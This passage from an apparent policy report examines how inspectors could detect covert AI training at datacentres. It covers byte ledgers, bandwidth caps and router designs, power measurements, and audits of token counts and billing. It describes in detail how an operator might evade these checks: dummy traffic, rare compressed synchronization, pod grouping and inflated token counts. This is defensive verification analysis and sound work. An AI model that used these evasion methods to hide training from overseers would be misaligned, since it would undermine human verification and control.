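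Frequent testing has the same effect on a large site. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work on one GPU. That is too little data for a reliable rate, but if that rate held, a site with 1,000 GPUs would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day.

Errors are often not independent. A pod that generates images may trigger the test every day because its traffic exceeds a limit meant for text. If 25 of the honest pods always triggered the test for such reasons, they would still be flagged after a month, along with the 10 cheating pods. Only 29 per cent of the flagged pods would be cheating, and testing for another month would not improve that figure. The inspector would have to find out why the flagged pods trigger the test, for example by comparing them with image services elsewhere, or use a different kind of evidence.

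Missed detections can persist in the same way, because a disguise that passes the test today will probably pass it tomorrow, and an operator who knows the test will choose one that passes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* reports simulations of site-wide power use in which the strongest disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute windows, but a full day's observation caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. If the 288 windows in a day had been independent chances of detection, hardly any run would have escaped, so the runs that did were presumably hard to detect all day.

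An inspector can make errors more independent by varying the links, time scales and traffic features it examines, and can keep some of these choices secret until the traffic has passed. Tests based on the same byte counts will still tend to produce the same errors.

### The missing experiment

As of late November 2026, no published experiment appears to test cover traffic as a disguise for training. Kimpson's comes closest, but he measured electrical current on one GPU running a small model, and did not test the detector against an operator who adjusts the disguise to defeat it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured network traffic and tried infrequent synchronization, but did not add dummy users or padding. The 95 per cent detection rate in the example above is therefore an assumption, and nobody has measured a comparable figure for padded traffic in a data centre.

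A useful experiment would have to avoid the faults critics found in fingerprinting research. The researchers should build the detector on one cluster and test it on another some months later, with real services, failed jobs and research experiments left in the data. A separate team should choose the disguises without telling the people who run the detector. The results should include false alarms per pod per month and the detection rate for each kind of training, because an average could hide the kinds the detector misses.

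## Using total volume and duration, and capping them

Even without a tested detector, an inspector can learn a lot by adding up bytes. Dummy data can only raise the total, so a low total over several weeks rules out heavy real traffic, whatever its timing. Slowing a training run lowers its traffic rate but not its total, because each exchange of gradients is the same size whenever it happens.

### Adding up the bytes

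In the DeepSeek-R1 example, a pod that exchanged gradients at every step would send about 1.34 terabytes per step, and a 72-GPU serving unit needs about 1.4 megabytes a second. Suppose that the training run has 10,000 steps, a number chosen only for illustration:

10,000 steps × 1.34 terabytes ≈ 13,400 terabytes, or about 13 petabytes

1.4 megabytes a second × 86,400 seconds × 90 days ≈ 11 terabytes

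The run moves about 1,200 times as much data as the serving unit does in 90 days. At ten seconds a step it would finish in 28 hours, but would still stand out in a quarterly total. To keep it within the serving unit's normal rate, the operator would have to stretch it over about 300 years.

Totals are less useful for detecting training that synchronizes rarely. With one exchange every 500 steps, the same run would move only 27 terabytes, about two and a half times the serving unit's total for 90 days. If the operator could also compress each exchange a hundredfold, the run would move 0.27 terabytes, which normal variation would hide. A longer run is easier to detect. One that kept the pod busy for all 90 days would take about 780,000 steps and move about 2,100 terabytes with rare synchronization, or 21 with compression as well. That 21 terabytes is about twice the serving unit's total, but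 a service that used more bytes per token could move as much.

### A running account

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, already relies on totals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how the agency tracks nuclear material from production through storage and use. The paper proposes auditable receipts for computing work.

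An inspector could keep a similar ledger of bytes for each pod. Every hour, the inspector would enter the bytes that an independent meter counted in each direction. The operator would declare how many tokens the pod had served and which models it had loaded. The inspector would multiply the tokens by an agreed number of bytes per token, add the sizes of the declared model files, and carry forward any bytes that the declaration did not explain. Because an operator can copy files but not plutonium, this ledger can't prove as much as a nuclear one and can only show how many bytes remain unexplained.

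Carrying the remainder forward exposes small excesses that a daily test would miss. Suppose a serving unit averages 121 gigabytes a day, varying randomly by about 24, and hidden work adds 10. The variation hides the excess on any one day, but after 90 days the excess totals 900 gigabytes, while the random variation in the total is only about 230 (24 × √90).

Counting traffic over a longer period does not correct a wrong conversion factor. If the agreed number of bytes per token is 10 per cent too low, a pod that serves users as claimed will show about 1.1 terabytes of unexplained traffic after 90 days. The inspector should therefore measure bytes per token on the site's own software, and measure it again whenever the message format changes.

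The ledger also has to cover every hour, because a 100-gigabit link can carry 45 terabytes in one hour, four times the serving unit's total for 90 days. If a meter fails, the inspector should assume the link ran at full speed for the missing time unless other evidence shows that the pod was idle.

The inspector adds up the accounts of all the pods on the site and compares the sum with the traffic at the building's edge. If the pods only serve users, the two totals should match after an allowance for repackaging at the gateway. A hundred serving pods would send about 1,100 terabytes in 90 days. If ten of them trained together for 10,000 steps, their accounts would contain an extra 134,000 terabytes that never reached the edge. This comparison doesn't depend on the operator's token counts, but the operator would have to declare legitimate traffic that stays inside the building, such as calls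 to internal databases.

### From detecting to limiting

Measuring total traffic reveals a violation only after the data have moved, whereas a bandwidth cap slows the violation down. The operator may send anything that fits under the cap, including dummy data, but training under it takes longer. The inspector has to check that the limiting device works and that no other link leaves the pod, but does not have to classify traffic or judge whether an unusual service is what the operator claims.

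One exchange of 1.34 terabytes takes about three hours at a cap of 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) a second. It takes about 15.5 days at 1 megabyte a second, the hard limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggested after their experiment on two servers. The table shows how long the illustrative run of 10,000 steps would last, assuming ten seconds of computing per step and chips that sit idle during each exchange. The last row uses a cap that Scher and Thiergart proposed as an example.

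| Cap per direction | One full exchange | Exchange at every step | Exchange every 500 steps | Every 500 steps, compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Seconds to minutes | Little more than 28 hours | 28 hours | 28 hours |
| 125 MB/s (1 Gbit/s) | 3 hours | 3.4 years | 3.6 days | 28 hours |
| 1 MB/s | 15.5 days | 425 years | 312 days | 4.3 days |
| 125 KB/s (1 Mbit/s) | 124 days | 3,400 years | 6.8 years | 26 days |

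All three caps would stop ordinary pre-training. Under the gigabit cap, however, training with rare synchronization would take only about three times as long as an unrestricted run. Nobody has shown that the savings in the last column can be combined for a model of this size, but a cap meant to last for years should allow for that possibility.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that a cheater could train for longer, but don't consider this a major concern, because a reasonable limit would slow training by a factor of perhaps 100. Judging by the table, the slowdown depends on the cap and the training method. A cap also works better alongside a running total of the data moved. A pod that used the full gigabit for 90 days would move about 970 terabytes, roughly 90 times what the serving unit needs, so the parties could add a quarterly allowance well below that total.

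### The fixed set

The idea of limiting the links between groups of chips comes from the "fixed set", a 2024 proposal by Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. A manufacturer would assemble chips into a pod with fast internal links and very slow external ones, so that buyers could run models on the pod but could not easily join many pods into a training cluster. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents a similar restriction as a more targeted alternative to denying countries chips altogether. It leaves the right limit on external bandwidth to further research and warns that the restriction could hinder other kinds of work.

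A set of chips fixed permanently at the factory causes practical problems, because chips in large clusters fail and have to be replaced. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an adjustable cap instead. Each chip would have a cryptographic identity and exchange data only with a limited number of other authorized chips, and only a regulator or another trusted body could change that number. Both the fixed set and the adjustable cap depend on chips that can detect tampering and shut down. The paper also warns that a few compromised devices could act as a bridge between pods. An inspector therefore can't conclude from a sample of intact chips that a site is compliant, and needs a count of every link that leaves each pod.

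The idea has since appeared in trade policy proposals. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, lists fixed sets and bandwidth limits among the features that could make chips eligible for export.

Scher and Thiergart adapted the fixed set to chips already in use. Their version puts the limit in the networking equipment, with a physical switch between a slow mode of about 1 megabit a second and a normal mode of about 400 gigabits. The switch's position would be visible to inspectors and cameras. The parties could remove the equipment if an agreement changed, but a government that left the agreement could also remove it quickly.

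The example limit of 125 kilobytes a second is based on estimates for Llama 405B of about 85 kilobytes a second for serving and 13 megabytes a second for training with rare, compressed exchanges. It is meant to slow even that kind of training by a factor of about 100.

They also checked this limit against pipeline parallelism, in which different pods hold different layers. For a deep, unusually narrow model spread over 128 pods, the cap would allow 12.5 tokens a second. Allowing for hundredfold compression raises this to 1,250 tokens a second, about 2,000 times slower than the training of Llama 405B.

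Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that another group, Amodo, built a prototype in 2026 that uses programmable network processors to limit bandwidth for each server tray in a rack. Work on protecting model weights from theft has produced similar controls. Anthropic's security measures, for example, limit outgoing bandwidth, so some operators already have experience working under a cap.

### Lucid's design

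Lucid Computing, a company that builds verification systems, published a design in 2026 that sets a much looser cap and adds two other restrictions. The operator would divide a site's GPUs into pods with just enough memory to serve the largest permitted model. For a model of 6 trillion weights, which the company takes as the size of today's frontier models, a pod would be a 72-GPU rack. A device at each pod's boundary would limit traffic to 1 gigabit a second in each direction, averaged over a minute. A router would send each user request to a random pod, and pods could receive data only through that router, so no pod could reliably send data to a particular other pod.

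The company derived the cap from the most that a pod could do while serving, which is limited by how fast its chips can read prompts. Lucid assumes that the rack reaches half its peak speed, or 3.6 × 10^17 operations a second, and that reading a token takes 8 × 10^11 operations. The pod can therefore read at most 450,000 tokens a second. As text, that is 1.8 megabytes a second, or five to six with a generous allowance for packaging. Prompts full of images could bring in 60 megabytes a second, about half the cap of 125.

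The estimated slowdown applies to a cheater who wants a model of 60 trillion weights, ten times the assumed frontier. Training needs memory for gradients and other working data as well as for the weights. Lucid allows 8 bytes per weight, or 480 terabytes, but a pod has only 30.5 terabytes of fast memory. At least 16 pods would each have to hold a slice of the model. Every token would cross the 15 boundaries between slices twice, once forward and once backward, with about 8.2 kilobytes per crossing after fourfold compression. Without restrictions, the cheater could process 12,000 tokens a second for every pod in use:

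12,000 tokens a second × 30 crossings × 8.2 kilobytes ≈ 2.95 gigabytes a second per pod

2.95 gigabytes ÷ 0.125 gigabytes ≈ 23.6 times slower because of the cap

23.6 × 15.7 ≈ 370 times slower with random routing

The factor of 15.7 is 480 divided by 30.5. About one pod in 16 holds the slice that a message needs to reach, so a randomly routed message reaches one of those pods about once in 16 attempts. Lucid rounds the result down to "at least 350" and predicts a slowdown of 1,000 to 10,000 times in practice.

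The company gives the example of a training run of about 10^27 operations, which would occupy 440 unrestricted pods for three months. With a 370-fold slowdown, the same run would take 10,000 pods (720,000 GPUs in total) about four years.

### How far the estimate holds

Lucid has a commercial interest in verification systems, and the figures come from an analysis that Anthropic's Claude generated in a research mode. Nobody has built the complete design or tried to defeat it, though Lucid says it is working on a prototype to test at a partner's cluster. The calculation favours the cheater in several ways, for example by assuming that chips never wait for data they could have fetched earlier and that no machine fails. The real penalty for the methods it covers would therefore probably be larger. The calculation can't rule out methods that nobody has thought of, and Lucid calls the results engineering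 estimates, not proofs.

The estimate depends heavily on random routing. If the operator could decide which pods sit behind which router, it could group them so that random delivery no longer mattered. By the company's figures, the slowdown could then fall to about 25 times, so the reference run would take 10,000 pods about 100 days instead of four years. Lucid therefore recommends that an auditor assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly. After each reshuffle, a cheater would need 30 to 70 hours per pod to move its slice of the model, including the gradients and other working data, through the capped link.

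The estimate also depends on the size of the forbidden model. A model twice the size of the assumed frontier would fit in the memory of four pods. If computing per token shrinks in proportion to model size and the data per crossing stays the same, the same formula gives a slowdown of about 75 times. The run would also be smaller, so 10,000 pods could finish it in about two months. The design is therefore much better at preventing a tenfold jump in size than a series of smaller steps.

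Lucid does not claim to cover models that fit in a single pod, fine-tuning, or reinforcement learning within a pod. These exclusions are broad, since training DeepSeek-R1 takes about 5.4 terabytes at 8 bytes per weight, which fits in the 13.5 terabytes of memory on the rack's GPUs. Lucid argues that the router and cap would still prevent such runs from using several pods efficiently. This is true if the pods synchronize at every step, but a gigabit cap makes a run that synchronizes every 500 steps only about three times slower. An agreement that restricts models of this size would need a much lower cap or a different kind of check.

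Scher and Thiergart had already concluded that limits probably have to be below hundreds of megabits a second. They cited researchers who used a pipeline method called SWARM to train a model of one billion weights with good efficiency over links of 500 megabits a second. Lucid's cap is twice the speed of those links, and Lucid relies on the memory and routing restrictions to compensate.

A lower cap seems possible for text. Lucid's calculation puts text prompts at no more than 6 megabytes a second, so a cap of 100 megabits (12.5 megabytes) a second would still allow twice that. It would also make every estimated slowdown ten times larger. The weak case would go from a 25-fold slowdown to a 250-fold one, and the reference run would take 10,000 pods nearly three years. Only pods that process images would need the gigabit cap, and an inspector could examine those more closely.

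### Honest exceptions

The most common exception to a bandwidth cap is loading a model. At 125 kilobytes a second, loading Llama 405B would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest switching to high bandwidth occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. The agreement should limit the bytes sent in each high-bandwidth window as well as its length. At 400 gigabits a second the model loads in about 16 seconds, but an hour-long window would let through 180 terabytes, enough for about 220 full exchanges of gradients. If the window allows only inbound traffic, the pod can receive a model but can't send back updates.

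Under the gigabit cap, a model of 6 trillion weights stored at one byte each takes about 13 hours to load. That may be acceptable for a pod that keeps one model for months, but not for a company that switches between thousands. Loading such a model once a week brings about 78 terabytes into the pod over 90 days, seven times the serving unit's normal traffic. The inspector should record loads separately, with the time, size and fingerprint of each file, so that they don't hide an excess in ordinary traffic.

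Images and video are harder to accommodate. Scher and Thiergart are unsure how to deal with them, but suggest keeping many pods for text only and putting the remaining pods under additional oversight. Compressing the data before they cross the limited link might also help. A typical high-definition video stream uses about 5 megabits a second, so a pod capped at 1 megabyte a second could send one stream at a time, while a cap of 1 gigabit a second would allow 200. An operator who declares a video service can reasonably ask for the higher cap, but should then expect questions if few videos leave the building.

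A GPU pod needs little outbound traffic for backups, because serving doesn't change the weights and operators can store users' conversations outside the pod. If a pod generated 100,000 tokens a second, backing up all its answers as plain text would take about 35 gigabytes a day. A single gradient exchange for DeepSeek-R1 is as large as 39 days of those backups. However, engineers sometimes copy a crashed machine's memory, which could run to terabytes, so the agreement needs a procedure for these copies. It could require engineers to examine them on a machine inside the pod.

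### What a cap asks of operators

Operators would have to reorganize their software as well as their cables. Under Lucid's design, a pod may only receive requests and return answers. To search the web or run code, a model writes a structured request, and a program outside the pod carries it out and sends the result back as a new prompt. Lucid expects this to be fairly easy for text generation and classification, but disruptive for work that depends on interactive debugging or direct access to data.

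Random routing also adds computing, because a pod can reuse its work on earlier turns only if the conversation returns to it. Suppose a user adds 50 tokens to a conversation of 1,500. A pod with the stored work reads 50 new tokens, while a randomly chosen pod reads all 1,550, which is 31 times as many. The waste would be greatest for agents, because their histories are long. Lucid's cap allows for the extra traffic, but the company doesn't estimate the extra computing and says the effect on performance needs more research. It suggests letting an overloaded pod refuse new requests for about ten seconds, with a limit on how many pods can do so at once, since a cheater could use the refusals to steer messages.

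An operator who splits a service between prompt pods and answer pods would have to put both inside one capped unit, which makes the unit larger and leaves more room for training within it.

Research experiments pose a further problem because they often need fast links between many machines. An agreement could set aside a limited number of chips without bandwidth caps for this work and require the operator to declare what each experiment does. The inspector could then leave the capped pods largely alone and concentrate on the uncapped chips.

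## Checking traffic against power, token counts and bills

A ledger of bytes relies on the operator's own count of the tokens each pod has served. The operator can inflate that count to explain a pod's activity and run dummy sessions at the edge to generate matching bytes. But producing tokens takes chip time, which uses electricity, and customers pay for many of the tokens. An inspector with the token counts and the records of chip time, power use and billing can check whether they are consistent.

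An operator can forge any one of the traffic, power, token or billing records. Forging them all consistently is harder, mainly because different people hold them. The inspector's tap counts the bytes, a meter or the grid company measures the electricity, and banks and customers have their own records of payments. The token counts and job schedules come from the operator alone and would match each other whether or not they were true, so they are weak evidence until a record from another source supports them.

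Baker and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for comparing the computing done with the computing declared. They consider chips easier to account for than the other ingredients of AI, because AI chips have few other uses and fill large buildings, whereas a dataset or an algorithm takes up almost no space.

### The books of one unit

Take Cankaya's pod of 256 GPUs in 32 servers again, and suppose that the operator declares 385,000 output tokens a second all day:

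385,000 tokens × 86,400 seconds ≈ 33.3 billion tokens

33.3 billion tokens × 250 bytes ≈ 8.3 terabytes sent to users

256 GPUs × 24 hours = 6,144 chip-hours

32 servers × 10.2 kilowatts × 24 hours ≈ 7.8 megawatt-hours

33.3 billion tokens × $2 per million ≈ $66,500

The 10.2 kilowatt figure is Nvidia's maximum power rating for its own server with eight H100 GPUs. Cankaya used the same price to estimate the pod's revenue at $100,000 a day, but he assumed 50 billion tokens a day, about 50% more than 385,000 a second would produce.

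The table shows how far each record could differ from these figures at an honest site that really did write 33.3 billion tokens.

| Record | Expected per day | Main reasons for a difference | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent to users | 8.3 TB | Packaging of the tokens | 0.07–8.3 TB |
| Chip-hours needed | 6,144 | Software, length of prompts | 4,900–8,600 |
| Electricity | 7.8 MWh at full power | Servers seldom run at full power | 4.7–7.1 MWh at 60–90% of full power |
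| Revenue | $66,500 | Prices, discounts, free use | $0–85,000 |

The range for bytes is the widest but the easiest to narrow, because the inspector can measure the message format on the site's own software.

The range for chip-hours comes partly from differences in software. The pod's speed is based on DeepSeek's figure of 14,800 tokens a second for a server that only writes answers. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 per server for open-source software running on 12 rented servers. At LMSYS's speeds for reading and writing, the same work would need about 4,900 chip-hours.

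The upper end comes from prompts. Cankaya's division of the servers allows for about 1.15 prompt tokens per answer token, but DeepSeek's users sent about 3.6. At DeepSeek's ratio, 33.3 billion answer tokens would take 8,600 chip-hours, more than the pod has. The pod would be fully busy at 23.7 billion answer tokens, and an inspector who counted only answer tokens would wrongly conclude that 29 per cent of it was idle.

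The number of requests that serving software processes together can make a bigger difference. Large batches get the most output from each chip, while small ones give each user a faster answer. *InferenceX Articles*, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a configuration in which raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each GPU's output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. An operator could therefore explain about thirty times as many chips for the same output by claiming to run a premium fast service. The tap can test this claim if the service streams one token per message, because tokens would reach each user about every 4 milliseconds instead of every 40.

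The model of chip matters too. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of a million tokens at $0.082 on Nvidia's GB200 rack and $0.59 on the older H100, at 54 tokens a second per user. Published speeds also go out of date quickly. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, report a hundredfold improvement in 26 days after a new AI model came out. An inspector who used the launch-day figure a month later could overestimate the chip time the operator needed by a factor of a hundred.

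Electricity use has a narrower range but is a weaker guide to what the chips were doing, since training and serving can use similar amounts. It doesn't follow the number of requests closely either, as the night-time readings from Zheng and colleagues' platform showed. The cost of electricity is almost no use to an inspector, because at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour the pod's bill would be about $630 a day, less than 1 per cent of its expected revenue.

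### A day that DeepSeek published

DeepSeek has published figures for one day of its service, from noon on 27 February 2025. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces them: 608 billion prompt tokens, 168 billion answer tokens, and the average speed of each kind of server. From these figures an inspector could work out how many servers the service needed:

168 billion ÷ (14,800 × 86,400) ≈ 131.4 servers writing answers

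608 billion ÷ (73,700 × 86,400) ≈ 95.5 servers reading prompts

Dividing DeepSeek's token totals by its stated speeds per server gives 226.9 servers. According to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*, the service occupied 226.75 on average. The figures probably match so closely because DeepSeek calculated the speeds from the same totals, so the match confirms its arithmetic but not its token counts. DeepSeek didn't publish its electricity use or its external traffic, the two records that an outsider could have measured. In Cankaya's format, the answers would have produced about 42 terabytes of traffic.

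Revenue matches the token count less well. At the prices of DeepSeek's R1 model, the tokens were worth $562,027, while renting the GPUs at $2 an hour would have cost about $87,000. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* says real revenue was lower because many requests went to a cheaper model, the website and app were free, and prices fell at night. Low revenue is therefore weak evidence that an operator has exaggerated its token count.

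### What the margins can hide

Suppose an inspector works through these records for a pod of 256 GPUs and finds that declared work explains 70 per cent of its capacity, give or take 10 points. The unexplained 20 to 40 per cent is equivalent to 51 to 102 GPUs working all day. At a site with 200,000 GPUs, the same shares amount to 40,000 to 80,000 GPUs. The 10-point error alone is equivalent to 20,000 GPUs, four times the size of the 5,000-chip sites that Scher and Thiergart feared could train a large model together.

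Watching for longer doesn't reduce this error if it comes from a wrong estimate of speed, just as it doesn't correct a wrong figure for bytes per token. If the inspector assumed DeepSeek's speeds but the pod ran at LMSYS's, the declared work would account for only 56 per cent of capacity instead of 70.

The usual innocent reason for unexplained capacity is that chips are idle, because a company that serves the public needs enough machines for its busiest hour. DeepSeek's service occupied 278 servers at its peak, and on average about 18 per cent of that capacity was free. DeepSeek says in its overview that it moves servers to research and training at night, so training used some of the spare capacity without any cheating.

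An agreement that limits training therefore has to deal with spare capacity explicitly. The operator could switch off unneeded servers, so that a meter on their supply shows almost no power. The operator would then respond more slowly to a sudden rush of users, because the servers would have to restart and reload the model. An operator who keeps spare chips running may have good reasons, but has to show what those chips are doing.

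Baker and colleagues describe three ways to narrow the margin. In one, the inspector calculates how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (a chip's peak operations per hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves, and it can range from below 1 per cent to around 90. The inspector has to assume a high value, because an operator more efficient than assumed would have spare chip time that didn't show in the accounts. But a high value penalizes an honest operator with worse software. If the inspector assumes 40 per cent and the operator achieves 30, the inspector can account for only 750 of every 1,000 chip-hours the work took. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on what engineers achieve in practice and helping the operator to reach it, perhaps with compensation, though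 this would transfer technology to a rival.

An inspector can also estimate operations from the chips' power use. This is easier for serving than for training, because in training the chips often repeat calculations to save memory. The energy per operation still depends on the type of arithmetic, the clock speed and the temperature, so a power reading may give only several possible counts, such as one if the chip was training and another if it was serving. Another method counts only the chip-hours in which the chip's power use or data traffic follows the pattern expected of the declared work.

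An inspector could also measure serving speed by running the declared model on one of the operator's pods with a recorded mix of requests. A cheating operator would want this test to run slowly, since a slow pod needs more chip-hours to produce the same tokens. The inspector should compare the result with the best published speed for the same chips and repeat the test after each major software update.

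### Power readings beside traffic records

Electrical measurements can also show what kind of work the chips are doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 GPU and recorded 930 five-second samples of training, serving and non-AI programs. Their classifier distinguished the three with 97 per cent accuracy on language models that were not in its training data. The most effective disguise they tried cut detection of training to between 48 and 88 per cent, depending on the model, but an extra test for the brief dip in power when the weights change raised it to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. In simulations, the site-wide method in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training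 runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, so an ordinary billing meter is too slow and would give only the energy total. When Kimpson ran his single-GPU detector continuously, it caught all 188 training episodes hidden among periods of serving, typically within three seconds.

Traffic records can help where these methods fall short. The site-wide method detects any regular cycle, whatever its cause, and a large enough battery between the chips and the meter could smooth the cycle out. Kimpson's method requires the inspector to record idle chips as carefully as busy ones. When Kimpson left idle chips out of the recordings of honest work, the detector raised alarms almost all the time the chips were idle, so the mistake was obvious. When he used idle recordings to set the alarm threshold but not to train the detector, it missed all 188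 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work.

Power and traffic will sometimes disagree, and the disagreement can tell the inspector where to look:

- **Power pulses regularly, but little data passes between pods.** If the taps cover every link, ordinary training across many pods is unlikely. The cause may be training inside one pod or a harmless cycle in the power equipment. The storage network would show whether the pod is saving checkpoints.
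- **Power is steady, but large amounts of data pass between pods in both directions.** Smoothing the power doesn't reduce the data, so the inspector should give more weight to the traffic and ask what it was.
- **Power is low, but the edge is busy.** A pod that sends 8.3 terabytes a day while drawing a fifth of its rated power is probably sending data that no model wrote.
- **Power is high, but the edge is quiet.** The chips are doing something whose results stay inside the building. It may be training, or lawful work such as research experiments.

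If an operator trains in secret and sends enough dummy data to match the traffic of a busy service, both power and external traffic will be high, as they would be at a site that is serving users. The inspector then needs evidence from the links between pods or from the content of the messages.

Baker and colleagues warn that power readings need checking, because a site may have hidden cables or unmetered generators. An inspector can compare the readings with the heat the cooling system removes. One meter for the whole site is cheap, but it also counts the power used by cooling and other equipment. Measuring each chip separately could mean adding thousands of sensors inside the servers.

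### Who counts the tokens

The serving software counts tokens as it produces them, and the operator's billing system uses those counts. Customers can check part of the count, because they have their prompts and the answers they received. Many companies also charge for a reasoning model's working but hide it or show only a summary, so customers usually can't check that part.

Hidden working also weakens the link between tokens and bytes. If the 256-GPU pod's working were four times as long as its answers, as at Alibaba, and stayed inside the building, only 6.7 billion of its 33.3 billion tokens would reach users, and the expected traffic would fall from 8.3 terabytes to about 1.7. An operator could therefore explain low traffic by exaggerating the hidden part, without sending any extra data.

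Researchers have studied this problem because a company could overcharge users by inflating its count of hidden tokens. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) called for audits that check whether a reported count is reasonable without revealing the model's reasoning. *CoIn* (2025) proposes that the company give an independent auditor fingerprints of the hidden tokens, arranged so that the auditor can verify their number and test samples for relevance to the answer. In experiments, it detected inflated counts up to 94.7 per cent of the time. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) instead estimates the count from the prompt and the answer alone.

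Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, tested both methods and a third, statistical one, and found that all three could accept false counts. In the worst case, the reported number averaged almost 16 times the true one. Even when the user could see all the working, a company could overstate its token count by about 50 per cent without being caught, partly because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. Hoque and colleagues attribute these failures to each method's reliance on evidence that the audited company had supplied or could influence.

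A company that overcharges and an operator that hides training both benefit from an inflated token count. If the 256-GPU pod generated 22 billion tokens and the operator reported 33 billion, the reported tokens would appear to account for all of the pod's chip time, while about a third of that time would be free for other work. Hoque and colleagues recommend tying the count to evidence that the company doesn't control, such as hardware that certifies what it ran or a repeat of the computation on someone else's machines. An operator could also store the model's hidden reasoning and let the inspector's device fingerprint it as the pod produces it.

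*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) describes tests of 15 commercial services, based only on their responses. Seven behaved as if the provider were making the output longer to charge more. This is only suggestive, since a model may give long answers for other reasons. For an inspector, these extra tokens are less of a problem than invented ones, because the chips had to generate them.

### Tokens that nobody pays for

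Many legitimate tokens bring in no money. The table gives an invented but plausible breakdown of the pod's 33.3 billion tokens, with paid tokens priced at $2 per million.

| Use | Tokens a day | Revenue | Evidence besides the operator's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | 16.6 billion | $33,300 | Payments, customers' own logs, traffic at the edge |
| Free users | 8.3 billion | None | Accounts, traffic at the edge |
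| The company's own staff and programs | 5 billion | None | Staff accounts, interviews, the work produced |
| Text written to train other models | 3.3 billion | None | Stored files, traffic on the storage network |

Revenue would account for only half of the operator's token count, so an inspector who compared the two would see a large gap even at an honest company. The operator should therefore declare each use separately, and the inspector should check each one against evidence specific to that use.

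Use by free users is the easiest unpaid use to check, because their requests cross the edge. Confirming that these users are real people is harder and requires identity checks. Internal use may never cross the edge if the company's programs run in the same building. It can also be large, since software companies now use AI agents to write much of their code. To check internal use, the inspector could interview the employees who are supposed to be using the service.

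Text written to train other models has no user, and the company may want to keep it secret, but it does leave files. At four bytes per token, 3.3 billion tokens a day make about 13 gigabytes of text, and a tap on the storage network can fingerprint the files as the machines write them. An operator who has deleted the text it claims to have produced should expect the inspector not to count those tokens. If an agreement also restricts the later stages of training, the inspector may need to investigate the text too, because models write practice answers during reinforcement learning.

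### Invoices, payments and confirmations

An invoice shows only what the operator says it sold. A payment is better evidence, because the customer's bank also has a record of it. Financial auditors go further and write directly to a sample of customers and banks to confirm purchases and balances. An inspector could likewise ask large customers for their own usage logs, which many keep to control costs. If invented customers accounted for a fifth of billed tokens, a random sample of 20 customers, weighted by billed tokens, would include none of them only about 1 per cent of the time.

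Payments don't translate neatly into tokens, because subscribers pay the same amount each month regardless of use, and some customers buy through another cloud company, which keeps part of the price. Bills usually cover a month, so they can be used to check a monthly total but not a particular day's traffic. If the company is state-owned, one ministry may be paying another, and an outsider may be unable to see either one's bank records.

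Auditors also have to get evidence directly from its source. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after its auditors, Ernst & Young, failed to confirm €1.9 billion that it claimed to hold in accounts at two banks in the Philippines. When the auditors asked, both banks said the account documents were forged. According to the Financial Times, Ernst & Young had earlier relied for years on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee, instead of asking the bank in Singapore that supposedly held much of the money.

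Direct confirmation is less useful when the customer exists but is working with the seller. Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, invented more than $300 million of sales between April 2019 and January 2020, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It used related companies to create false transactions. Some employees also inflated its expenses by more than $190 million, created a fake database of operations and altered bank records. The Wall Street Journal reported that companies linked to the chairman had bought coffee vouchers in bulk. One of those buyers, if asked by letter, might well have confirmed the sale.

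Investigators uncovered the fraud at Luckin Coffee partly by counting customers. They sent about 1,500 people to watch its shops, recorded 981 full days of trading on video and collected more than 25,000 receipts. From these, they estimated that Luckin had overstated items sold per shop by at least 69 per cent in the third quarter of 2019 and 88 per cent in the fourth. They also found that order numbers sometimes skipped ahead during the day, which made it look as if the shops had received more orders than they had. The investment firm Muddy Waters published their anonymous report in January 2020, and in April Luckin admitted that an internal investigation had found invented sales.

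AI companies also sell credits in advance, so a friendly buyer could pay for billions of tokens it never uses. The inspector should therefore compare payments with the tokens each customer received, and check a large customer's declared use against the traffic going to its network addresses.

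## Confirming that requests come from real outside users

Comparing a customer's payments with the traffic to its network addresses doesn't show who controls the machines at those addresses. The customer may be a front for the operator, or a genuine firm that the operator asked to send requests. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment shows how easily requests can be generated. In place of users, a program sent their compliant service questions, image captions and video descriptions from public test collections at a fixed rate, which is how engineers normally test such systems.

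Traffic statistics can't show who sent the requests, because a replayed recording of real traffic has the same statistics as the original. Content fingerprints don't identify the sender either. The gateway device that Cankaya and colleagues propose records a hash of every request and response, but it overwrites connection details such as port numbers. An inspector can use its records to establish what someone asked, but needs other evidence to establish who asked it.

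### What counts as a real user

Many lawful requests don't come directly from a person. When an agent works outside the pods, as in Lucid Computing's design, the operator may supply the agent's software. The operator's own machines then send most of the requests, even though a customer started the task. The operator's staff and their agents are also lawful users.

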